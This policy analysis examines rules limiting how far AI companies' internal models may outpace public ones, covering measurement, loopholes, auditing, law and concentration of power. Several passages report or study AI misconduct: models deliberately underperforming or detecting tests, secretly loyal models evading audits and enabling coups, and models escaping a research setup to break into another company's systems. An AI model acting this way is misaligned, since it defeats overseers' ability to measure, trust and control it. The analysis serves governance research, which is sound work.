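The indexes could disagree because they use different benchmarks, even if all of them are calculated correctly. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model does on its own, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator concerned with AI research might also use Anthropic's index, but would then depend on benchmarks that the regulated company selected and that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic first published its scores only as a graph, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes its numbers from the image.

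A margin is unaffected by an error that raises all of Anthropic's scores by the same amount, such as a wrong zero point, because the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Under an absolute ceiling, the same error would ban a model that should be legal. An error in the size of a point does not cancel out, so it would widen or narrow the margin.

### What a small difference in scores can miss

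Measurement error is large compared with a five-point margin. Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% confidence interval about three points wide, from 145.3 to 148.5. The interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154, is nearly seven points wide. If two scores are each uncertain by plus or minus two points, and their errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about plus or minus 2.8. A measured gap of 5 could then mean a true gap of anything from about 2 to 8. The real uncertainty may be smaller for two models from one company, because their errors partly cancel if both take the same tests. A law would still have to set the burden of proof. If a regulator must show with high confidence that the gap exceeds 5, companies could in practice keep gaps of 7 or 8.

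The gap between internal and public models may become harder to measure. In METR's review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica observes that most of the evidence on Anthropic's progress comes from tasks with clear answers, so a small gap on an index could coexist with a larger gap in the ability to decide which experiments are worth running.

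An index also reduces all of a model's results to one number, so a model that is far ahead in a few subjects and ordinary in the rest gets a fairly ordinary score. OpenAI's unreleased Mathematical Olympiad model of 2025 may be an example. A company could keep a model internal that excels at designing AI experiments and still be within its margin, because few of the benchmarks test that skill.

Differences in computing power at run time create a gap even between identical models. A model usually does better on hard problems if it can reason for longer, try many solutions and pick the best, or divide the work among many copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users. The figure is loose, but even a much smaller ratio would matter. If staff can make a thousand attempts at a hard problem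 and a customer only one, staff will usually get better results, even though the index gap between their models is zero.

The definition of the margin should include test settings, because they affect the measured gap. According to 机器之心, for example, Kaplan's comparison with OpenAI tested Claude in Anthropic's best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which favours Claude. A fair test would run the internal model with as much computing power as any employee uses, and the public model with the most that a customer can buy. A second comparison at equal cost would show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

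### Ways to cheat on the score

A company can try to stay within a margin by making its internal model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project considers whether companies might train models to deliberately underperform when tested on AI research. It expects auditors to detect this by briefly training the model on such tasks, which should bring out an ability that it already has but is not showing, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail. A model might also behave differently in tests without any instruction from the company. Fable 5.2 scored highest of four recent Claude models on a measure of how well a model can tell that it is being tested.

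A company could also cheat by inflating its public model's score, though it would have no reason to do so under an absolute ceiling. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 intensively on tasks resembling the benchmarks, and its score rose by three points without any real improvement, staff could use an internal model three points better. This would be hard to punish, because companies already have commercial reasons to do well on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project recommends including private benchmarks, which companies cannot train for. The regulator would have to test companies' models on these benchmarks while keeping the benchmarks secret from the companies.

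Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. It uses no benchmark questions, gives a single number, does not reach its limit as soon as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before the later stages of training begin.

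A margin measured in loss, however, would miss much of the gap. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137. If a company had released GPT-4o and kept o3 private, its gap would have been 22 points on the index and almost zero in loss.

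Kaplan also thinks companies could distort loss more easily than an index score. Several changes to training make loss look worse without harming the finished model, and neither customers nor staff would notice. To lower an index score, a company has to make its product worse or lie about the results. This argument is convincing for the internal model, but it does not cover the public model, whose score a company would be tempted to raise.

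### One index or several limits

Separate limits on the most concerning abilities could supplement a general index. The AI Futures Project suggests a version of the ECI focused on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. Kaplan proposes tracking pretraining loss as an early warning, a capabilities index after training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain. Separate limits would catch some specialized models whose strengths an average hides. But each would use fewer benchmarks, so its scores would be less certain and easier to train for.

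In cybersecurity and biology, a margin conflicts with the filters that make public release safer. Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). If testers switch the filters off, the two models score the same, so the measured gap is zero even though ordinary customers cannot use the abilities being tested. If testers leave the filters on, the public model does much worse on dangerous tasks, as Anthropic intended. To comply with a cybersecurity margin, Anthropic would then have to weaken the filters or stop its own staff from using the unfiltered model. An absolute limit on who may use such abilities would suit these fields better.

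AI research raises the same difficulty, because Fable 5 also had a filter for work on frontier AI models. Measuring a margin without the filter would treat customers as equal to Anthropic's researchers even on requests that the filter blocked, while measuring it with the filter would mean comparing the researchers' model with the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8.

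## What counts as internal use and as public release

Any limit on the gap has to define which internal uses of a model it restricts and what kind of outside access counts as release. Companies would have strong reasons to look for loopholes in both definitions, because a loophole in either one could let them legally keep their best model to themselves.

### Which internal uses a rule covers

Anthropic's own wording is the narrowest so far. Its 14-day commitment, as Häggström quotes it, covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The word "aimed" matters because a team could speed up the next model without aiming to. For example, using the new model to make Anthropic's current products cheaper to run would free chips for experiments.

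The AI Futures Project's rule also covers research that a new model merely assists, whatever the aim. Nearly everything in an AI company assists research to some degree, including contracts to buy chips, so a law would need a cut-off. One candidate is the list of "privileged tasks" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which includes AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the company's core systems. Under that list, legal and office work would stay outside the rule.

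A ban on all internal use would be the easiest to enforce, since any logged session with the model would be a violation. But it would also end the kind of monitored internal use in which Anthropic found faults in Claude Mythos Preview that a 24-hour check had missed. A company could still get around the ban by moving work outside the company. For example, a friendly contractor could use the new model to generate training data, then sell the data back. The AI Futures Project anticipates this loophole in its proposed limits on computing power, and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A limit on the gap would need a similar clause covering the model and its output wherever the work takes place.

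### Testing, safety research and monitoring

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its nine-month rule, because all three can reduce risk and may need the newest model. Safety researchers, for instance, want to study the model that worries them, and an older model may be poor at monitoring a much more capable one. But the group would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to abuse, and a company could plausibly abuse them.

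Testing how well a model does AI research requires giving it AI research to do. A company could fill such a test with open questions from its own laboratory and keep the useful answers. A law could require test problems with known solutions, or let only the testers see the results. Monitoring could be misused in a similar way, because a model that checks other models' code for sabotage is also assisting research if it explains how to improve the code. Limiting its output to a warning or an approval would be safer.

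Safety research is the hardest to separate from capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. A regulator would also know less about any project than the company does. The group therefore suggests judging the work by whether the company publishes it. The company would set aside a share of its computing power for safety research, publish the results and nearly all the code, and do no safety research with the rest of its computing power. It could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its competitors would also benefit from work that it alone had paid for. The share might start at 5%, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went into capabilities, and rise to about 25% once the arrangement worked.

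The group acknowledges that a company that must publish its code may keep its production code out of the experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to the models people use.

Without the exemptions, people and older models could still test a new model, but the new model could not work as a researcher or a monitor. That would be a real loss, particularly over nine months, though an auditor could see whether a company was following the rule.

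### Unfinished models, science and mathematics

Training is a use of the model, because during reinforcement learning the unfinished model generates the data that improve it. A law that barred companies from using a model to improve future models could accidentally ban reinforcement learning if it counted each saved snapshot as a separate model. The law would need to allow a model to generate data for its own training.

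A company could then slip real work into the practice. For example, the unfinished model might be asked to speed up the program that will train the next model. It tries ten thousand versions, and engineers copy the best one into the company's software, but all of its work still counts as training. To prevent this, a law could allow the results of practice to be used only to change that model's weights. The law should also cover stored output, since a company could generate a large amount of training data now and use it later. The AI Futures Project lists this stockpiling as one of the main weaknesses of a pause in training.

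A rule that covers only AI research would exempt scientific and mathematical work. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have used its unreleased Mathematical Olympiad model of 2025 to prove theorems indefinitely, whereas a rule that covers all use would have required it to wait or release the model. The exemption could weaken a rule meant to slow AI research, because some mathematics is AI research. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a mathematical result can make training cheaper. Lifland quotes Amodei's remark that companies have long used AI to make their chips' mathematical operations more efficient.

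Publishing the result would again remove much of the advantage, though the company would have had it first. If the purpose is instead to prevent exclusive power, the exemption is a mistake even for work unrelated to AI, because the only company able to make certain discoveries in chemistry or materials may gain as much from them as from a better model.

### Which versions count as public

Patel would have let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research in 2026 only if Fable was also available to the public. Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with added filters, so he evidently counts a version with stronger safeguards as a release of the underlying model.

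The example is complicated because the model that Anthropic's staff began using in February was Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic never made generally available. If a law required the release of the same model, Anthropic could never have used Mythos Preview for AI research. If the law accepted any public model at least as capable, Fable 5 would have qualified from 9 June. The second version is more sensible, but it requires comparing the models' capabilities, which are hard to measure, rather than just checking dates.

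If the public model refuses to help with frontier AI research, as Fable 5 did and Patel would allow, outsiders learn little from the release about the ability that matters most for the next model. Companies could also use such refusals to release a model in name only. A classifier that flags biology, chemistry, security and anything resembling machine learning might divert a few requests in a hundred, or it might divert most difficult programming, so that customers would pay for the new model and mostly get the old one. A law could list the subjects a company may filter and cap the share of ordinary requests that the filters may divert. Outside testers could check that share with a sample of harmless questions.

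A company could more simply keep customers away through price or speed, by charging a thousand times what a model costs to run or allowing ten requests a day. A law could tie the price to the cost of running the model and require the same speed that employees get. It could also take actual use into account. The AI Futures Project has separately proposed that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on serving customers, and a law could reserve part of such a share for the newest model. Regulators would have to be careful, since a large new model can be expensive and slow for legitimate reasons.

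Access for vetted customers is the most important borderline case, because companies already release models this way. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview. If that had counted as public release, Brinton's rule would have allowed AI research with the model from that day, instead of nine weeks later, when Fable 5 was released. Patel's 90 days would have ended on 6 July instead of 7 September. But almost nobody outside those organisations could have used the model during those nine weeks.

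*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, reports that California and New York both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. If a limit on the gap used that definition, a company could comply by giving one friendly customer access. It would be better to require that anyone who meets published conditions can buy access, and that access continues for as long as the company uses the model internally. Without the second requirement, a company could release a model and withdraw it the next day.

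A company may also have no say in who gets access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A law would have to specify whether such a release counts as public.

### How inspectors could check

An inspector has to find out which models a company has, when it trained them, and what its staff do with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed design for collecting this information. The paper proposes limiting the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, but the same records would also work for a limit on the gap between internal and public models.

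Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the user and the time, along with the code and data for research jobs and the model for jobs that run one. For each session with a model, the log would show whether the output feeds into training and link to any AI research jobs the session launched. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish a summary, including descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it had classed as harmless, and an outside auditor would verify the summary. To enforce a waiting period, the auditor could search the logs for research jobs launched from sessions with a model still in that period.

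The logs have to cover all of the company's chips, even though a waiting period doesn't limit computing power. Otherwise, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the company could run the barred model on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be tolerable for a cap on a company's total research computing, but it is more worrying for a ban on using one model, since 6% of a frontier developer's chips could run a great many copies of it.

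Classifying the work is harder than recording it. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they cannot define it precisely. For example, using a model to repair the company's storage system is maintenance, but it becomes capabilities work if a training run is waiting for the repair. Kwon and Casper describe the underlying difficulty: when a system speeds up the development of its successor, the company labels it research but in practice already relies on its work.

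Advice from the new model would be particularly easy to hide. Suppose a researcher discusses an experiment with the new model for an hour, then writes the code with an older one. The log would list no research job launched from the first session, even though the most valuable part of the work happened there. An auditor could notice this by reading the transcript, so companies would have to keep transcripts of all internal sessions. A simpler rule would deny the new model to everyone who works on training future models. Researchers could still get a colleague in another department to ask it questions for them, but they couldn't do this often without someone noticing.

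The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, but they would need to work inside the companies. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators can ask staff which models they use and compare the answers with the logs.

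Evaluators can also test whether the company's own monitoring works. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* But a few evaluators cannot read the work of thousands of employees and many more AI agents. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI models as assistant auditors, since a company could wipe their memory afterwards to protect its secrets.

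Employees may notice violations that logs don't record. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify limits on computing power, if the penalties were harsh. Whistleblowers currently have little protection. California's law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Kwon and Casper, and New York's law has no equivalent. A programmer who saw a colleague using a barred model would probably not be protected in either state.

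A fixed fine could be small compared with the value of several months' lead over competitors. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that civil penalties for breaking federal AI rules should depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Kwon and Casper also list two other options: holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misreport what internal models can do, and restricting a company's public releases until it complies with the rules on internal use. Restricting releases would backfire as a penalty for exceeding a limit on the gap, because a company that cannot release anything falls further out of compliance. Ordering the company to stop using the internal model would make more sense.

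Even with full access, auditors cannot prove directly that a company has no better model than the one it has released. They can only rule out particular ways it could have one. A full account of the company's chips would make a pretraining run difficult to hide, because such runs are enormous. But a modest amount of further training can also improve a model, and is much easier to miss. The strongest system may also be a known model with better tools and more computing power, which a search for unknown weights would not find.

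### What the law requires now

Kwon and Casper compared three sets of rules and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026. The rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which signatories agree to follow. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically. The federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

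| Law or bill | Main duties on internal use | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use; review the risks before using a model "extensively" | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, and register as a developer every two years | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports within 72 hours |
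| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report once the model is on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Give the government code, training data and weights on request | Whatever officials know to ask for |

None of the four limits the gap. A company that assesses its risks and files every report on time may keep its best model private for as long as it likes, however far ahead of the public one it is. The federal bill would ban some deployments, but only those outside the developer's custody, so a company could avoid the ban by never releasing the model. The EU's code comes closest to addressing the gap. It requires the detailed report to describe how a company has used a model to develop other models, but it doesn't limit that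 use.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, and a limit on internal use would have the same gaps unless it were drafted carefully. One gap is uncertain scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when its internal use is extensive. The EU's act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption, but this reading is untested.

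The rules can also miss changes made to a model between assessments. If a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and adds new tools every day in February, it may in effect have a different model by March. Under the state laws, the company sets the criteria for what counts as a substantial change, so small updates could escape these rules, just as they could evade a waiting period. The EU ties new assessments to changes in capability, but it also leaves much of the judgment to the company.

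Regulators also lack information about internal models. They can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis, but an internal model produces none of these. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. New York's register lists the companies that develop frontier models but not the models. This is the most serious of the three gaps for a limit on internal use, because a regulator who does not know about a model cannot measure how far ahead of the public models it is.

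Later proposals would mostly require more reporting and measurement. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the US advocacy group ARI, counts internal use as deployment. Under this blueprint, developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and would report any major change within four business days. A frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026 would have the government's AI testing centre measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Amodei's waiting period would go further by temporarily forbidding some uses, but it remains a principle for future legislation.

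### When the government blocks a release

Limits on the gap push companies to release their models, while governments increasingly want the power to block releases. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

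Suppose, as before, that a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and has it ready for release on 1 March, but the government blocks the release for 60 days. Under Brinton's rule, the company's researchers could start using the model on 30 April. Under Patel's, they would wait until 29 July. A three-month release deadline would expire on 1 April, and because the company could not lawfully release the model by then, its staff would have to stop using it. Under a capability margin, the block would keep the public score from rising, so staff could not use any model too far above that score, including later ones. Only a plain waiting period would be unaffected.

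For the limit to keep its purpose, a company must stop using a blocked model internally too, at least for the work the limit covers. Suspending the limit during a block, on the grounds that the company is not to blame, would give the company exclusive use of a model because the government had found it too dangerous for anyone else. The company might then welcome a block, and could prolong its advantage by making no effort to fix the problem.

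That would make every block far more powerful. An official who delayed a product would also halt part of the company's research, and could use this power to punish a company the government disliked. Events in the US in 2026 give some reason for concern. The president's June order set up a voluntary 30-day review and gave the government no authority to approve or block launches (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But by July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to people who spoke to CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. ARI goes further than CNBC's sources and says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

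CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration's testing framework, finalised in August, was still secret in September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A limit that turned such decisions into orders to stop research would need much firmer rules about who makes the decisions and why.

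Amodei would give the government power over both releases and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. ARI proposes tighter limits on emergency orders. An order to halt development, internal use or release would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. There, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These conditions would suit an order blocking both internal use and release, though a court might find it harder to judge a model that only the company's employees have used.

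A block on all internal use would also prevent the company from repairing the model. The company would need an exemption to find the fault, retrain the model and retest it. Auditors would again have to distinguish repairs from improvements.

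## Whether a limit would stop one company from keeping an exclusive lead

Some supporters of a limit worry more about who controls the result of AI research than about its pace. Patel expects his public-first rule to prevent an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company. Without a limit, a company could train a model that is better at AI research than anything its rivals can use, and keep it internal. Its researchers would then work faster than its rivals' researchers, so its next model would be further ahead, and the company could keep that one internal too. After enough rounds, its private model could be so advanced that rivals cannot catch up and no auditor or government is able to check it.

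Amodei accepts part of this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk. He pointed out that the companies control large datacentres and know best how to use their models, and that some have daily contact with many millions of people.

### From a research lead to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what such a lead could result in. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning. Models at the time were far less capable than that.

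Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could do their work and obey a single person. An army could also buy what looks like an ordinary AI system but secretly obeys an executive at the company that trained it. Even if armies and governments never adopt AI on a large scale, a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman hacking or strategy. A limit on the gap between internal and public models mainly addresses this exclusive access.

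Forethought expects access to narrow partly because fewer companies will be able to afford frontier training, and partly because the first one to automate AI research could widen its lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, which came out about three years earlier and could barely stay on topic for a page. The 40% is a forecast about something nobody has observed, but even a much smaller speed-up would turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

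Access could also narrow inside the company. Many employees currently know what the best models can do because they have to use them for their work. Once AI has replaced most of these employees, a chief executive could direct the research while hardly anyone else sees it.

By then an outside check might not work. The leading company would know far more than any auditor about how to plant or find a hidden loyalty. If the company's own AI systems did the audit, they might share the loyalty they were looking for. A secretly loyal model could also do badly in tests on purpose so that outsiders underestimated it. A small group in this position could hack military robots, build weapons in secret, or use superior political advice to dismantle legal checks step by step. It might not need to control much of an army, since ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

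Each of these steps is uncertain, and the last ones are very speculative. The early steps would matter even without a coup, because a company that nobody could catch up with or inspect would have great power even if it obeyed every law.

Forethought's advice on sharing AI depends on the ability. It would ideally make general intellectual work and strategy available to the public, because these are much more dangerous when only one group has them than when everybody does. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, then to others. It would keep weapons research from the public and have several government bodies oversee it. For AI research, it recommends access for many employees, independent auditors and government AI safety institutes, but not for the public. When a company cannot release an ability, Forethought wants trusted outsiders, including legislators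 from more than one party, to have the same access as the company's executives, or at least to see how the executives use it.

A limit on the gap would therefore carry out only part of Forethought's advice. It would work well for capabilities in strategy and general work, but for hacking and weapons Forethought recommends giving selected outsiders access, which none of the main proposals for a limit requires.

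### Which step each limit interrupts

A simplified calculation shows how differently the limits would affect a lead. Suppose company A's best model is 5 points ahead of company B's on a capabilities index. Suppose also that for every point by which A's researchers have a better model to work with than B's, A's lead grows by 0.1 points a month:

monthly growth of the lead = 0.1 × (best model A's researchers may use − best model B's researchers may use)

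Without a limit, both companies use their own best models, so the difference in tools equals the lead, and the lead grows by 10% a month. The table compares this with several limits, assuming that preparing a release takes two months and that B's researchers may use A's public models unless otherwise noted.

| Rule for both companies | Lead at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
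| No limit, and A releases nothing | 5 | 16 | 49 |
| Two-month waiting period, and A releases nothing | 5 | 14 | 36 |
| Margin of 5 points | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Public release first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Public release first, but public models refuse AI research | 5 | 14 | 36 |
| Public release first, but A's extra computing power adds 1 point a month | 5 | 17 | 29 |

The growth rate is invented, so only the pattern matters. A waiting period slows the use of each new model for research, but company A's models stay exclusive and its lead still compounds. A margin lets company B work with a model at most 5 points below A's, so the lead grows steadily instead of accelerating. A public-first rule gives both companies the same tools, so the lead stops growing but doesn't shrink. If public models refuse AI research, B has to use its own models, and the public-first rule is no better than a waiting period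 for this purpose.

A release deadline works like a limit on the capability gap that loosens as progress speeds up, because a company's internal models can improve more before the deadline. Under an absolute ceiling, company A would lose its advantage in tools once company B also had a model at the ceiling.

The limits differ most in how they affect a company that releases nothing, which is Safe Superintelligence's plan until it has built superintelligence. Of the rules in the table, only the one requiring public release first would keep such a company from using its own models for AI research.

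### Giving rivals the same model

Releasing a model to the public doesn't ensure that rivals can use it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in the weeks before GPT-5 launched. A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would address this by requiring a company that deploys a model internally to serve it to researchers at rival companies as well. The company would not have to release the model to the public.

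The proposal aims to weaken the motive for automating AI research. Suppose Google DeepMind's Gemini is excellent at science and mediocre at coding, while Anthropic concentrates on coding. Anthropic can build a Claude that codes very well, then use it to build another Claude that beats Gemini at science. A lead in coding becomes a lead in every other field, and any company that neglects AI research loses. If DeepMind's researchers could also use the coding Claude, Anthropic's advantage would vanish. DeepMind might even win, because it could combine that model with its own better scientific data, which Anthropic wouldn't have.

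Each company would then have a reason to let the others pay for research-capable models and to spend its own money on data or other parts of training that it doesn't have to share. If they all did this, investment in such models would fall and AI research would slow, without any regulator having to judge which models are dangerous.

Whether that happens depends on how much of a model's value comes from sales. Say a better coding model costs $10 billion to develop and would bring in $7 billion from customers, plus a research advantage worth $6 billion. A company would build it today but not under internal model transparency, which removes the $6 billion. If customers would pay $12 billion, the company would build it under either system. According to the proposal, coding models earn a great deal, and the rule would remove only one motive for building them. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario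 Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, partly because of demand for its coding tools. Rivals would also pay for their access, so they would not benefit from the model for free.

The author concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall at first, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. A later agreement to slow down would need the consent of more companies. This is a serious drawback for anyone who mainly wants to slow AI research, but a much smaller one for someone worried about one company winning.

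Several practical problems remain. A law would have to list the companies that must share and stop them from serving weakened versions or charging absurd prices. Rivals would send their research questions to the leader's computers, so they would want strict guarantees that nobody there could read them. But inspection would be simpler than under most limits, because rivals would know what they were supposed to receive and would complain if they didn't get it, although they could not report a model the company had kept secret. The AI Futures Project has proposed much broader openness, with companies disclosing every new training method to the public, but that would require an international agreement and much more monitoring. Internal model transparency could begin among American companies alone, though they would lose some of their lead over China.

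Jeremy Howard, who founded the research group Answer.AI, would go further and put the leader at a disadvantage. In a June 2026 thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He presents this as a consistency test for companies that say they want a slowdown, though he would rather open up AI research than slow it. The frontier could still advance under this rule, although Howard argues that it would by definition stop. The second company could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and the two would then swap roles. The leader could also continue with its own second-best model. Still, the rule would do more than any in the table to stop one company from pulling far ahead, because it would shrink the lead.

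*Model access for third parties*, a forum essay, supports giving the public access similar to that of insiders, as a protection against concentrated power. It argues that giving trailing companies this access would have less benefit, because they presumably have good models of their own. That assumption holds while the companies are close together, but it would fail if one company got far ahead, which is the outcome internal model transparency is meant to prevent.

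### What outsiders would learn

Sharing a model also reveals what it can do and how it fails. In July 2026, as Kahn recounts, OpenAI models escaped from a closed-off research setup and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The model that led the attack was for internal research only. Under internal model transparency, safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have tested it beforehand and might have found problems that OpenAI missed. Their commercial interest in publicising a rival's faults would make them diligent testers, though not neutral. A law could give the same access to independent evaluators such as METR.

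Governments may know even less than rivals do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" in *Under the Radar*. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the order named those two models and no successors. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month and that the controls did not apply to it. If so, a foreign employee barred from using Mythos 5 could have used a stronger model.

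The president's order of 2 June has a similar loophole, because its voluntary tests cover only models that a company plans to release. Officials might learn of other models during development, but the order does not make clear whether they could test them. The institute estimates that the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026, and it thinks restricted releases to security organisations have probably widened the gap since then. It also fears that a foreign government could steal an undisclosed model and attack American infrastructure with better tools than the defenders have.

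The institute offers three remedies: extend the voluntary tests to undisclosed models, require companies to give agencies access to those models, or require regular reports on what the models can do. Each would apply as soon as a model, at any stage of development, matched or beat the company's previous best on a classified set of tests. This trigger is well designed because a company could not avoid it by renaming a model or calling it unfinished.

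A limit on the gap would close only part of the loophole. A public-first rule would bar companies from doing AI research with models unknown to the public. But spies could still steal a trained model from the company's servers before its release, and a 90-day waiting period might give them more time to do so. Defenders would need access to the model during the wait, which the institute's second remedy would provide.

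Giving access only to government agencies creates a different danger. Forethought's list of people who might seize power includes heads of state and military officials, and *Model access for third parties* also raises concerns about giving the government too much access. If only the company and the president's staff could use the best model, a small group could abuse it, and those who might stop them would have weaker tools. Forethought therefore wants the legislature and outside auditors to have access too.

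### Too powerful to centralise or too powerful to distribute

Kahn quotes David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as writing in August 2026 that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only large companies can easily follow.

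Sacks was arguing against regulation, although his slogan sounds like an argument for limiting the gap. He objected to any agency that would test and approve models, comparing it to the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues. A limit would need some agency to measure the gap and inspect companies' internal use. Someone who shares his fear of centralised AI must therefore choose between trusting competition to keep the companies close together and accepting a regulator that would force them to share.

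Amodei rejected this description of his position, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power it requires. He thinks open models, whose weights anyone can download, would help only partly because people still need chips to run them.

Other critics of concentration object to companies deciding who gets access at all. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that an institution in that position starts to see itself as the technology's governor, however thoughtful its leaders are. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same problem in Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which strengthened important defenders before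 others got the model but let a few people at a private company choose who could prepare. Matthew Petti argues in the magazine *Reason* that strict controls on AI research would also deprive the public of defences against harmful uses of AI.

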